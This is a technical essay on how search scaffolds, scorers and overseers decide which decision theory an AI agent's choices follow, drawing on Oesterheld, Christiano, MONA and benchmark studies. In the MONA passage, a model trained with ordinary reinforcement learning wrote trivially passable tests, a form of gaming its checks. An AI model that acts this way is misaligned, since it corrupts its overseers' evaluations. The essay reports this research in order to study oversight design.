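| 3 | 1.23 | 1.53 | Browsing | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.24 | Part number | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.33 | Part number | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.40 | Browsing | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.37 | 1.44 | Browsing | 0.2 | 0.55 |

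On pass 4, the part number gets 0.4 + √(ln 3 / 1) = 1.45 and browsing gets 0.5 + √(ln 3 / 2) = 1.24. The code tries the part number even though its average is lower. With w = 0, it would have kept choosing browsing unless the average for browsing fell below 0.4.

The code still needs a rule for the final pick. If it picks the action with the highest average, it types in the part number (0.60 against 0.55). If it picks the action with the most visits (four against three) or follows the path with the best single return, it browses. Someone who knows only that an agent "uses Monte Carlo tree search" can't tell which action it will choose.

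### When the model imagines the results

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a design in which nothing happens outside the program until the search is over. The same language model proposes actions under one prompt and serves as a world model under another, describing the situation that would follow from a given situation and action. For the final choice, taking the path with the highest return often gave the best results.

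RAP was tested on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. LLaMA-33B, a small model by today's standards, solved none of the six-move puzzles when it reasoned step by step. With 20 passes of search it solved 42%, slightly more than the 40% GPT-4 solved without search.

The returns in these tests were only partly utilities. One part measured how many of the goal's conditions a move had met, and the other was the log probability that the model gave to the move. In one comparison, the search solved 88% of the puzzles with both parts, 46% with only the move's probability, and 21% with only the goal conditions. The move's probability was useful, but it measures how likely the model is to suggest the move, not how good the result is, so a search that uses it favours what the model already tends to do.

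RAP's published algorithm also stores only one predicted result for each action and reuses it on later passes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that several well-known methods treat each action as if it could have only one result. This is harmless when the actions are steps in a proof, but not for the software update in the voting example, which has a 15% chance of a fault. In 85% of searches, the model would predict a working update and the tree would store that result. The code would then compare 10 for deploying with 0 for holding back, and deploy, although the expected value of deploying is −6.5. If the model proposed the deployment in three different wordings, the tree could hold three separate results, and at least one would be a success 99.7% of the time.

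More passes don't correct a wrong prediction, because RAP explores an action by asking the same model about it again, not by taking the action and seeing the result.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on records of structured text environments predict a single step in those environments with about 99% accuracy. Errors compound over a longer path. If each step is right with probability 0.99, a 20-step path is entirely right with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, and with 0.95 this falls to 0.36. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models identified the next state well but got rapidly worse when they had to plan a whole procedure.

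One remedy is to have the language model write the world model as a program. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), such programs predicted all 24 paths of 20 steps without an error, while a language model predicting step by step got none right. The tests used small models that run on a laptop or desktop, so a frontier model might do better. The remedy also needs rules that someone can write down. The paper's checks confirm that a program runs and respects stated constraints, but not that its rules are true of the world.

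Other people's behavior is harder to specify. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the next board in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A model trained on game records predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when it saw everyone's orders and 20.8% when it saw only one player's. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, without such training, fell from 40.5% to 7.5%. When agents planned with these models, the models overestimated how often the plans would succeed.

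Their formula for the harder task contains a supposition. Write h for the history, a for the agent's orders, b for the other players' orders and o for the next board:

P(o | h, a) = Σ_b P(b | h, a) × P(o | h, a, b)

The first factor treats the agent's own orders as evidence about everyone else's. All the players write their orders at the same time, so the agent's orders can't affect the others, and a causal calculation would use P(b | h) instead. The two probabilities could differ in game records if, for example, people of similar skill tend to play each other. A model that learns from such records learns P(o | h, a), so a search that uses its predictions also treats the agent's orders as evidence, although no line of the code specifies this.

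Building a world model into the search also ensures that the agent uses it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that when a world model was an optional tool, many agents tended not to call it, and this tendency was stronger in larger and more capable models.

### When the code carries out the actions

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, a system that searches without a world model. The code executes each proposed action, reads what the environment returns, and later goes back to an earlier state to try something else. A language model scores each new node after receiving the real result, and the code combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action. When a path fails, the model writes a short account of what went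 wrong, which goes into later prompts.

On WebShop, a simulated shop, LATS with GPT-3.5 bought the right product for 38% of 50 instructions, compared with 32% when taking the best of 30 separate attempts. On 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, LATS answered 63% correctly, and a version of RAP with the same search tool answered 54%. In that test, the environment provided feedback on whether each answer was correct, which few real tasks do.

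Executing an action gives a different kind of evidence from imagining it. The search code sets the action and the environment responds, so the trial is close to an experiment and its result is evidence about P(s | do(a)). This holds only if the code's choice of action is independent of the hidden facts and nobody outside reacts to the trials themselves.

If the reset restores the hidden facts exactly, the search can discover them. With the two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, the search opens the first, finds the frog, resets, opens the second and finds the prize. An agent that couldn't reset should have walked away, but this one wins every time. If someone hides the prize again before the real choice, though, the search results no longer show where it is.

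Zhou and colleagues state that LATS assumes the code can go back to earlier states. In WebShop, LATS could make 30 trial purchases because no goods were sent. On a real website, the same search would result in up to 30 deliveries.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by sorting actions into safe and destructive ones. Scrolling or opening a menu is safe, while submitting a form may change something permanently. The code predicts which kind an action is from the type of button, then checks afterwards whether the browser sent data that could alter the site. It tries safe actions early and puts off destructive ones. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier nodes and makes the current page the new root. To go back, it repeats the earlier steps in a second browser tab and gives up if the pages no longer match. With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of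 WebArena, a standard set of web tasks. An assessor should list WebOperator's ordering rule with the utilities, because the rule makes the agent favour reversible actions whatever the model's scores are.

A newer design leaves the choice of node to the model. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the harness only saves and restores states. The model reads a short summary of every node, names the one to continue from and writes an instruction for the next stretch of work. The system uses neither averages nor UCT. After reinforcement learning, a model with 9 billion parameters resolved 54.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified this way, against 43.3% for a rival system built on the same model. In an inventory of this agent, the actions are still real, but the search rule belongs under "weights".

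Like best-of-N, both designs can choose only among the actions a model proposes. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026), in *SYMPHONY*, observe that repeated calls to one model tend to return very similar actions, so the branches of a large tree may differ little. Their system draws proposals from several models.

### A rescue that depends on a later choice

Suppose an agent is stranded in a desert and a driver comes by. The driver will take the agent to town only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. These predictions are right 90% of the time, both for agents that would pay and for agents that would not. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. This is a version of an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

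A standard search works back from the last choice. In town, paying leaves the agent with $999,000 and refusing leaves it with $1,000,000, so the search puts "refuse" at that node. The driver foresees this 90% of the time. The agent's prospects in the desert are therefore

0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000

Now let the code compare whole policies before the driver arrives. With the policy "pay if rescued", the expected value is

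0.9 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = $899,100

The search was correct about the town, because refusing is worth $1,000 more once the agent is there. Whether the agent should refuse is open to the same dispute as Newcomb's problem, but the two programs clearly differ.

Many agents search, execute the first action, and then search again from the new situation. Such an agent can't keep a policy of paying. Even if it chose the plan "ride to town, then pay" in the desert, it would compare the two options again in town and drop the plan. To follow the policy, the code has to store it and carry it out without comparing again, and a driver who could read the code would check whether it does.

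The search may also get the value of its plan wrong. It will use the correct 10% chance of rescue only if the source of that figure accounts for the later refusal. A world model that receives only "a driver approaches" might estimate the chance at 50%, and the search would then calculate an expected value of $500,000 for a plan that is worth $100,000.

A standard search can still do well if the agent can bind itself in advance. Suppose that, before the driver arrives, the agent can sign a contract that costs it $5,000 if it refuses to pay. In town, refusing would then leave $995,000 and paying $999,000, so the search selects "pay" at that node and the chance of rescue rises to 90%. Signing is worth any fee below $799,100, the difference between the two expected values. This works only if the proposer includes signing among the candidate actions and the world model predicts that the driver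 will take the contract into account.

### Causal and evidential theories for several steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. CDT has one natural extension and EDT has two. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e what the agent observes next, and u(e) its utility. All three theories value an action by

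V(h, a) = Σₑ P × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with the agent's policy after seeing e. They differ in the probability P:

- Sequential causal decision theory uses P(e | h, do(a)).
- Sequential action-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a), so the next action counts as evidence.
- Sequential policy-evidential decision theory uses P(e | h, a, π), where π is everything the agent plans to do later. The whole plan counts as evidence.

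Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy version of the causal theory would be no different from the action version, because interventions provide no evidence. They also rewrite the first two probabilities in terms of a hidden state s:

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

P(e | h, a) = Σₛ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

The two formulas differ only in whether the agent updates its belief about s on the action it is about to take. Past actions are part of h, so they count as evidence even in the causal theory. If there is only one possible hidden state, the formulas agree.

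In their main example of how the two evidential theories differ, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten and would enjoy petting it, but infected people are more likely to pet kittens. The agent can also pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a costly contract against two-boxing on offer before the prediction | Signs, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box |
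| Newcomb's problem, with the option to look inside first | Doesn't care about looking, takes both | Does not look, takes one box | Does not look, takes one box |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, pets | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet |

The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it plans not to pet any kitten it meets. It already takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, so the test no longer seems worth the fee. The action-evidential agent doesn't infer that it is healthy until it meets a kitten.

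None of the three agents pays the driver, not even the policy-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time consistent, meaning it must pick the best action at every point the agent could reach. In town the rescue has already happened and refusing is worth more, so a policy of paying is not time consistent. The agents disagree only about their prospects in the desert. The policy-evidential agent counts its planned refusal as evidence that it won't get a lift. The other two don't, and they expect $500,000 if they think they are equally likely to be the paying or the refusing kind.

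A standard search has the same structure as these theories, since it also assumes the best action at every later node. It doesn't match the policy-evidential theory, because the code gives the world model a situation and an action but not the agent's plans. When the world model predicts the results of actions, the search resembles the action-evidential theory if the model reports P(e | h, a) and the causal theory if it reports P(e | h, do(a)). In Blocksworld, RAP prompts the model for the new state after performing the action, which doesn't settle which of the two probabilities it reports. The distinction makes no difference in this puzzle, because the description leaves nothing hidden.

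When the search executes actions, it resembles the causal theory if each reset draws a new hidden state independently of the action being tried. If each reset restores the same hidden state, the search reveals that state, and the causal and action-evidential theories then agree. In Newcomb's problem, both would recommend taking two boxes once the state is known, which is why the evidential agents in the table avoid looking.

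These comparisons also assume that the search has run long enough. The averages in UCT include returns from poor later moves tried during exploration, and they approach the value of the best later move only as visits concentrate on it.

### Settings that change the choice

The order of the nodes can matter more than the search rule. In the rescue, the driver's decision normally comes first in the tree and the payment second, so the search picks "refuse". A programmer could instead make the first node a choice between the policies "pay" and "refuse", followed by a chance node for the driver, with a 90% chance of rescue under "pay" and 10% under "refuse". The same UCT code then compares $899,100 with $100,000 and picks "pay". That choice affects what happens in town only if the program carries out the policy it picked.

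The way the code combines returns implies an assumption about later moves. Wei and colleagues list averaging as typical for mathematics, the maximum for programs that tests can check, and the minimum for tasks where one weak step spoils the answer. In the search for the dishwasher part, averaging and the minimum (0.4 against 0.2) both favour the part number, while the maximum favours browsing (1.0 against 0.9).

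The code can also predict the agent's later moves instead of assuming the best ones. Suppose that in town the code simply executes the model's output, and the model always chooses to pay its debts. Suppose also that the agent in the desert can call a helicopter for $500,000, which would leave it with $500,000 for certain. If the search assumes the best action at the town node, which is to refuse payment, it assigns waiting for the driver a value of $100,000, and the agent calls the helicopter. If the search instead predicts that the agent will pay, it assigns waiting a value of $899,100, and the agent waits. The second search is correct here because it predicts what this system will actually do.

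A depth limit can exclude an action's benefit from the search. If the contract costs $100 to sign and the search stops before the driver's decision, the code counts a loss of $100 and no benefit. It doesn't sign unless the scorer assigns enough value to having a contract at the cut-off.

The exploration constant w has to suit the scale of the returns. Multiplying all utilities by a million never changes which action has the highest expected utility, but it can change the result of a UCT search. Suppose the search draws a new result on every pass, returns are in dollars, and w = 1. In 10% of searches, the first pass that tries the $100 contract ends with the agent stranded, for a return of −$100. The average return from not signing is never below zero. After two passes the exploration term is about 0.83, or 83 cents, and it grows so slowly that the code will in practice never try the contract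 again. If returns were in millions of dollars, the same code would soon try it again.

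## Which part prevails when proposer and scorer disagree

Suppose a best-of-N agent faces Newcomb's problem. Its proposer follows CDT and mostly suggests taking both boxes, but its scorer follows EDT and scores taking one box higher. Oesterheld's 2019 paper on approval-directed agency analyses a similar conflict, between an agent that tries to get a high score and an overseer who awards it. Each can follow either EDT or CDT, and which theory describes the whole system's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at before giving the score.

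### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a version of Christiano's essay, sketches how to build one using a program that answers questions in English as the scorer. For each action, the program estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1 if he had a few hours to answer. A loop of scaffolding code then picks the action with the highest expected rating.

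Christiano hoped that approval-directed agents would avoid fixing a decision theory in advance. An agent built to pursue a goal might never be able to correct a bad choice of theory. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the overseer of an approval-directed agent can give a low rating to any action with clearly repugnant consequences, even if the best current theory recommends it. This works only if the overseer's judgement, rather than a theory inside the agent, settles such cases. Christiano said that it would, as long as the overseer judges the action without seeing its results, and Oesterheld proved this.

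### The causal model

Oesterheld's model has five variables:

- A is the agent's action.
- H is the history of the world. It includes a past that may have influenced the agent and a future that the action may influence.
- O is what the overseer observes of H.
- K is information that only the overseer has about how to calculate the score, such as details of what the designer values.
- R is the score, which the overseer works out from A, O and K.

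The overseer also knows everything the agent knows. The score estimates U, the utility of the history, and there are two ways to calculate it:

- An overseer using EDT awards E[U | a, o, k].
- An overseer using CDT awards E[U | do(a), o, k].

The agent chooses actions to get a high score, and it too can estimate this score in two ways. It maximises E[R | a] if it uses EDT and E[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT.

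Suppose the agent has just taken one box, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and nobody has seen the money. An overseer who believes in CDT expects the agent to have made $900,000, as a follower of EDT would, because both accept that a choice already made is evidence about the forecast. But if she awards $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, the agent will take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To make it take both, she has to award something like $500,000 and $501,000, although she knows these are not the best estimates of what it earned.

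### Scoring the outcome or the action

Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. The observation tells her all she needs, so learning the action adds nothing:

E[U | a, o, k] = E[U | do(a), o, k] = E[U | o, k]

In the other case, someone secretly invests the money in things the overseer values, so she never sees the amount. Because she can judge only by the action, o drops out of both of her formulas. The same happens when an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents are doing in places she can't observe.

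| What the overseer scores | Agent | Overseer | Whole system | Boxes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | CDT | EDT | CDT | Two |
| Outcome | CDT | CDT | CDT | Two |
| Outcome | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Outcome | EDT | CDT | EDT | One |
| Action | CDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Action | CDT | CDT | CDT | Two |
| Action | EDT | EDT | EDT | One |
| Action | EDT | CDT | CDT | Two |

So the agent's theory decides when the overseer scores the outcome, and the overseer's theory decides when she scores the action.

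The proofs use the law of total expectation, under which an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. If 60% of parcels go by van and take 2 days on average, and the other 40% go by post and take 5, the average parcel takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 days.

Take an agent that uses EDT and an overseer that uses CDT. If the overseer scores the outcome, the agent's expected score is

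1. E[R | a] = Σ P(o, k | a) × E[U | do(a), o, k]
2. = Σ P(o, k | a) × E[U | a, o, k]
3. = E[U | a]

Line 1 weights each score the overseer might give by the probability of what she will observe, conditional on the agent taking a. Line 2 replaces do(a) with a inside the score, which changes nothing because o and k already determine the estimate. Line 3 applies the law of total expectation. The result is EDT's formula for U, so the overseer's use of CDT has no effect.

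If the overseer scores the action, the same pair gives

1. E[R | a] = Σ P(k | a) × E[U | do(a), k]
2. = Σ P(k | do(a)) × E[U | do(a), k]
3. = E[U | do(a)]

Line 2 holds because K is independent of the action, so P(k | a) and P(k | do(a)) both equal P(k). Line 3 applies the law again, which is valid because the probabilities under do(a) form an ordinary probability distribution. The result is CDT's formula. A CDT agent would therefore get the same value, because a score that depends only on the action and K has the same expectation whether we learn the action or set it from outside.

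### Applying the result to scaffolds

The simplest scaffold gets a score for every candidate and then acts:

```
1  best = max(options, by=scorer)
2  execute(best)
```

Here, `max` takes the place of Oesterheld's agent. It needs no decision theory, because it already has the scores and doesn't have to predict them. The proposer's decision theory affects the choice only through which actions it puts on the list. If the scorer uses EDT, it scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so the system takes one box even if nine out of ten proposals were for taking both. If the scorer uses CDT and assigns a 50% probability to the opaque box being full, the scores are $500,000 and $501,000, so the system takes both boxes, however many proposals were for taking one.

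In other systems, the real evaluation comes later, and the code has to choose by a forecast of it:

```
1  best = max(options, by=predicted_grade)
2  execute(best)
3  grade = grader(best, observe())
4  improve(predicted_grade, best, grade)
```

Suppose the grader counts the money and awards a grade equal to the number of dollars, whichever decision theory it uses. The predictor in line 1 has to estimate that grade before the boxes are open. If it uses P(grade | a), its estimates are EDT's usual 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. If it uses P(grade | do(a)), again with a 50% chance of a full box, they are 500,000 and 501,000. The choice between one box and two therefore depends on the predictor's decision theory.

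If `observe()` is removed from line 3, the grader receives only the action. A grader that uses CDT will then award 500,000 every time the system takes one box and 501,000 every time it takes two. An accurate predictor will forecast these numbers whether it uses P(grade | a) or P(grade | do(a)), so the system will take both boxes. Deleting one argument from a function call therefore makes the grader, rather than the predictor, determine the choice. For this reason, an assessor should record what information was available to each evaluation, when it happened, and which component produced it.

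How the predictor learned also matters, since it may not estimate the quantity its designer intended. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that EDT's calculation requires only records of similar agents' observations, decisions and results. A predictor could estimate the quantity EDT uses from logs without a causal model, whereas estimating P(grade | do(a)) generally also requires causal assumptions.

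Christiano's essay lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might use. If hindsight includes seeing what was in the box, the agent has to predict a rating of the outcome, so its own decision theory determines what it does. Oesterheld recommends that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer have her score each action before she observes anything new. This makes the scores less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

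Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, impose a similar restriction during training, but their aim is to stop a model from learning plans in which an early step corrupts a later evaluation. Their method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, which must not depend on seeing what the step led to. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while the restricted method did not. When the overseer's estimate depended on outcomes, such behaviour could return. The experiments show that developers can build training systems in which the overseer scores actions without seeing their consequences, though they don't test decision theory. Farquhar and colleagues warn that performance may suffer,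 because the model also won't learn very good strategies that the overseer can't understand.

### Scores that use both

Many graders see the action and an imperfect sign of its result. Oesterheld expects the two extremes to help with such intermediate cases but doesn't analyse the intermediate cases themselves. We can work them out for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the grader knows which boxes the system took and has a sensor that reports whether the opaque box was full, with equal reliability for full and empty boxes. At 50% accuracy the sensor gives no information, so the grader scores the action alone, and at 100% it reveals the outcome.

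Let the predictor use EDT and the grader CDT, with a sensor that is 80% accurate. If the system takes one box, the predictor expects a reading of "full" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The grader starts from a 50% chance of a full box whatever the action, and raises it to 80% after "full" or lowers it to 20% after "empty". The expected grade for one box is

0.74 × 800,000 + 0.26 × 200,000 = 644,000

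The table gives the expected grade for one box first, then for two.

| Sensor accuracy | Predictor EDT, grader CDT | Predictor CDT, grader EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 against 501,000 | 900,000 against 101,000 |
| 80% | 644,000 against 357,000 | 833,000 against 168,000 |
| 100% | 900,000 against 101,000 | 500,000 against 501,000 |

At 80% sensor accuracy, both systems take one box. With these payoffs, one component using EDT is enough to produce one-boxing at any accuracy from 52% to 99.98%, because two-boxing gains only $1,000 and even a slight evidential link between the choice and the million outweighs that. Anyone who wants a particular theory to govern a mixed system should follow Oesterheld's advice and make both components use it.

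### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem assumes that the score estimates utility, but Christiano's essay describes a rating that doesn't. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. But if crossing saves $100 and a collapse would cost $1 million, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −$9,901. Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate risky crossings low, or give ratings that reflect how good or bad each result would be.

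In Newcomb's problem, this kind of rating overrides the predictor's decision theory. A grader that checks the opaque box afterwards and rates whether the choice was the best one will always give 1 to two-boxing and 0 to one-boxing, because taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more whether the opaque box was full or empty. Even a predictor that uses EDT will predict those grades, so the system takes both boxes even though the grader saw the outcome. The word "best" in a judge's prompt may therefore affect the system's choice more than the decision theory used by any component.

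The overseer is also supposed to know everything the agent knows. Suppose the proposer has read that the predictor broke down and a coin flip decided whether to fill the box, but the code passes the scorer only the text "take one box" or "take both boxes". A scorer using EDT still assumes 90% accuracy, so it scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. With the proposer's information, EDT would have scored one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, and recommended taking both. The system's choice is therefore what EDT recommends given the scorer's beliefs, but not given everything the system knows.

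Christiano thinks the requirement is modest in one respect. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer only needs to judge which is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence, without finding out where it is. But a capable overseer may still lack some of that evidence. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku and outputs part of its solution. A cleverer overseer may find other solutions and still be unable to tell whether that part belongs to a valid one. Showing the overseer the agent's reasoning could help, if the overseer can understand it. A scaffold can easily pass on what the proposer read and wrote, but not everything its weights encode.

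Oesterheld's agent always takes the action with the highest expected score. `max` does this within the list it receives, but some code draws actions at random with probability proportional to exp(score). Suppose scores are in millions of dollars. If an EDT scorer gives 0.9 to taking one box and 0.101 to taking both, such code takes one box 69% of the time. If a CDT scorer gives 0.5 to one box and 0.501 to both, the code takes one box almost exactly half the time, so an observer who saw only the system's choices could easily fail to recognise CDT.

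A proposer that acts without a selection rule is even less likely to be a true maximiser. Training may have rewarded it for high scores, but training can only reinforce actions that the model tries. If it takes one box in 1 of 1,000 samples, there is a 45% chance that 800 training attempts include no one-boxing, in which case training can't reinforce one-boxing even if the scorer rates it higher. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues sampled training attempts in groups. Before training began, they calculated how many groups the new action could be expected to win in, and they found that this number predicted which of 400 training runs would take off.

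Oesterheld also assumes that we already know which theory each component uses, and leaves open which theory, if any, describes modern reinforcement learning. Early experiments don't support a single label. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen gave simple learning agents versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned the actions with the highest expected utility, and the researchers suggested looking to CDT for situations where those actions are undesirable. But if the predictor responds to the agent's policy, the agents that Bell and colleagues analysed can settle only on taking both boxes.

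### Sequences and other theories

The theorem covers a single decision, and Oesterheld asks whether it extends to several. A sequence of decisions can mix the two kinds of scoring, for example when a grader judges an early step by the action alone and a later step after seeing its result. "EDT" also becomes ambiguous, because Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend it to sequences.

The "action" in Oesterheld's model can be a whole policy. Scoring whole policies may lead to a different choice than scoring one step at a time, as in the desert rescue.

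Rating policies rather than single actions can also let a system choose to be unpredictable. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Bell and colleagues use, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If Death can predict the agent's policy, an agent that always picks the same city gets 0, while one that picks at random with equal chances averages 5. A `max` over the two cities can't randomise unless the scores vary, but a `max` over policies can select "flip a coin", provided the proposer suggests it and the code then flips one.

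Extending the result to other decision theories is easier in some scaffolds than in others. If the code simply executes the highest-scoring candidate, the scorer can use any theory that produces a number. A scorer that follows functional decision theory would make the system take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking case, as long as those actions are among the candidates. If a predictor has to forecast a grade, the proof requires both the predictor and the grader to calculate some form of expected utility, because otherwise the law of total expectation doesn't apply. Oesterheld says that the results carry over easily to variants of CDT and EDT that change only the causal model or the conditional probabilities. They don't necessarily hold for other predictors, such as one that goes by the worst possible grade. If the grader counts the money, that predictor would compare 0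 for one box with 1,000 for two and take both, whatever the probabilities.

Two copies of a program may make the same choice because they run the same algorithm, even if neither influences the other and the agent already knows their shared source code. A standard causal graph can't represent this link, so Oesterheld leaves it out of the model. One way to include it is to add the algorithm's output to the graph as a common cause of both choices. The proofs still apply, but intervening on that output changes both copies' choices, so a scorer using this version of CDT would recommend cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

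## Testing which part a choice comes from

An assessor can apply Oesterheld's theorem only after learning which decision theory each component follows. Nobody can determine that from a model's weights, so the assessor has to test for it. One test is to compare the action a model chooses by itself with the action that code computes from the same model's probabilities and utilities. Another is to run several models in several scaffolds and measure how much the choices change when the model or the scaffold is swapped.

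### Comparing a direct choice with a computed one

The software update in the earlier example gains 10 if it works and loses 100 if it has a fault. The assessor asks the model in a new conversation whether to deploy the update, in a second how likely it is to work, and in a third how good or bad each result would be. Code then works out a choice from the last two answers.

With two actions and two states, the calculation comes down to a threshold. Let c₁ be the cost of acting when holding back would have been right, and c₂ the cost of holding back when acting would have been right. Acting has the higher expected utility if the probability that it is right exceeds

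p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Deploying a faulty update means a loss of 100, and holding back a working one means a missed gain of 10, so the threshold p* is 100 / 110 = 0.91. If the model estimates an 85% chance that the update works, the code holds it back. If the model deploys when asked directly, its choice doesn't follow from its own numbers, and moving the decision into code would change what the system does.

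The questions need separate conversations because a model can read its earlier answers. After writing "85%", it may make a choice that fits that number when it would otherwise have chosen differently.

Each question also needs to be asked several times, because a model's direct choices can vary between runs. If a model takes one box in 80% of direct runs, and the code always takes one box when it computes from the model's numbers, the computed choice disagrees with 20% of the direct choices. That alone doesn't show a conflict between the code and the model, since two direct runs disagree with each other 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

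### Where the gap comes from

A direct choice can differ from a computed one because of the probabilities, the utilities or the way the model combines them. Researchers have measured all three, mostly on medical and business decisions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the probabilities without needing to know the model's utilities. The researchers gave four models patient data and asked in one conversation how likely a disease was, and in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, its action would add no information about who was really ill. But the action did add information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Knowing it cut the squared error of predictions by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. These averages are rough, since some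 tasks showed no improvement.

The same study also used the averaging rule from the check on P(s | a) above to test whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The models broke this rule by more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the action test didn't necessarily do well on this one. An expected-value program may therefore get inconsistent probabilities from a model whose choices mostly fit its stated beliefs.

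A broader test comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From a model's answers to some of the questions they inferred one number z per case, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision the formula was

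log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

Here α and β are constants fitted for each question. For capable models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It worked much less well for weak models.

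Utilities are a bigger problem, even for fairly strong models. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked the same four models about the same kinds of medical decision. They worked out which utilities for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain each model's choices, and also asked each model to state its own. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the one computed from its probabilities and each set of utilities.

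| Model | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs the model states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The researchers fitted the inferred costs to the models' choices, so some of the agreement in the middle column comes from the fitting. The last column applies to a program like DeLLMa, which gets both probabilities and utilities from the model. With GPT-5, such a program's choice would have differed from the model's direct choice in 42% or 76% of cases, depending on the reasoning setting. One reason is that the models' stated costs for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, were higher than their choices implied.

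Putting the model's own probability into the prompt raised agreement with inferred costs to between 85% and 100%. But it also changed those costs. The models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. A scaffold that shows a model its own probability may therefore change the model's apparent preferences as well as its information.

The remaining source of error is the formula. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) stated the costs in the prompt, so each probability allowed only one correct action. They tested six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) on 16,000 prompts about matters such as student dropout and equipment failure. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply. The models also gave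 different probabilities for the same evidence when the prompt mentioned payoffs.

Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to 5–8% for three of the larger models, while the smaller ones still got 15–50% wrong. Further training also helped by teaching the models to keep their original probability and apply the threshold to it. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs, where models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves 16–43% of the time.

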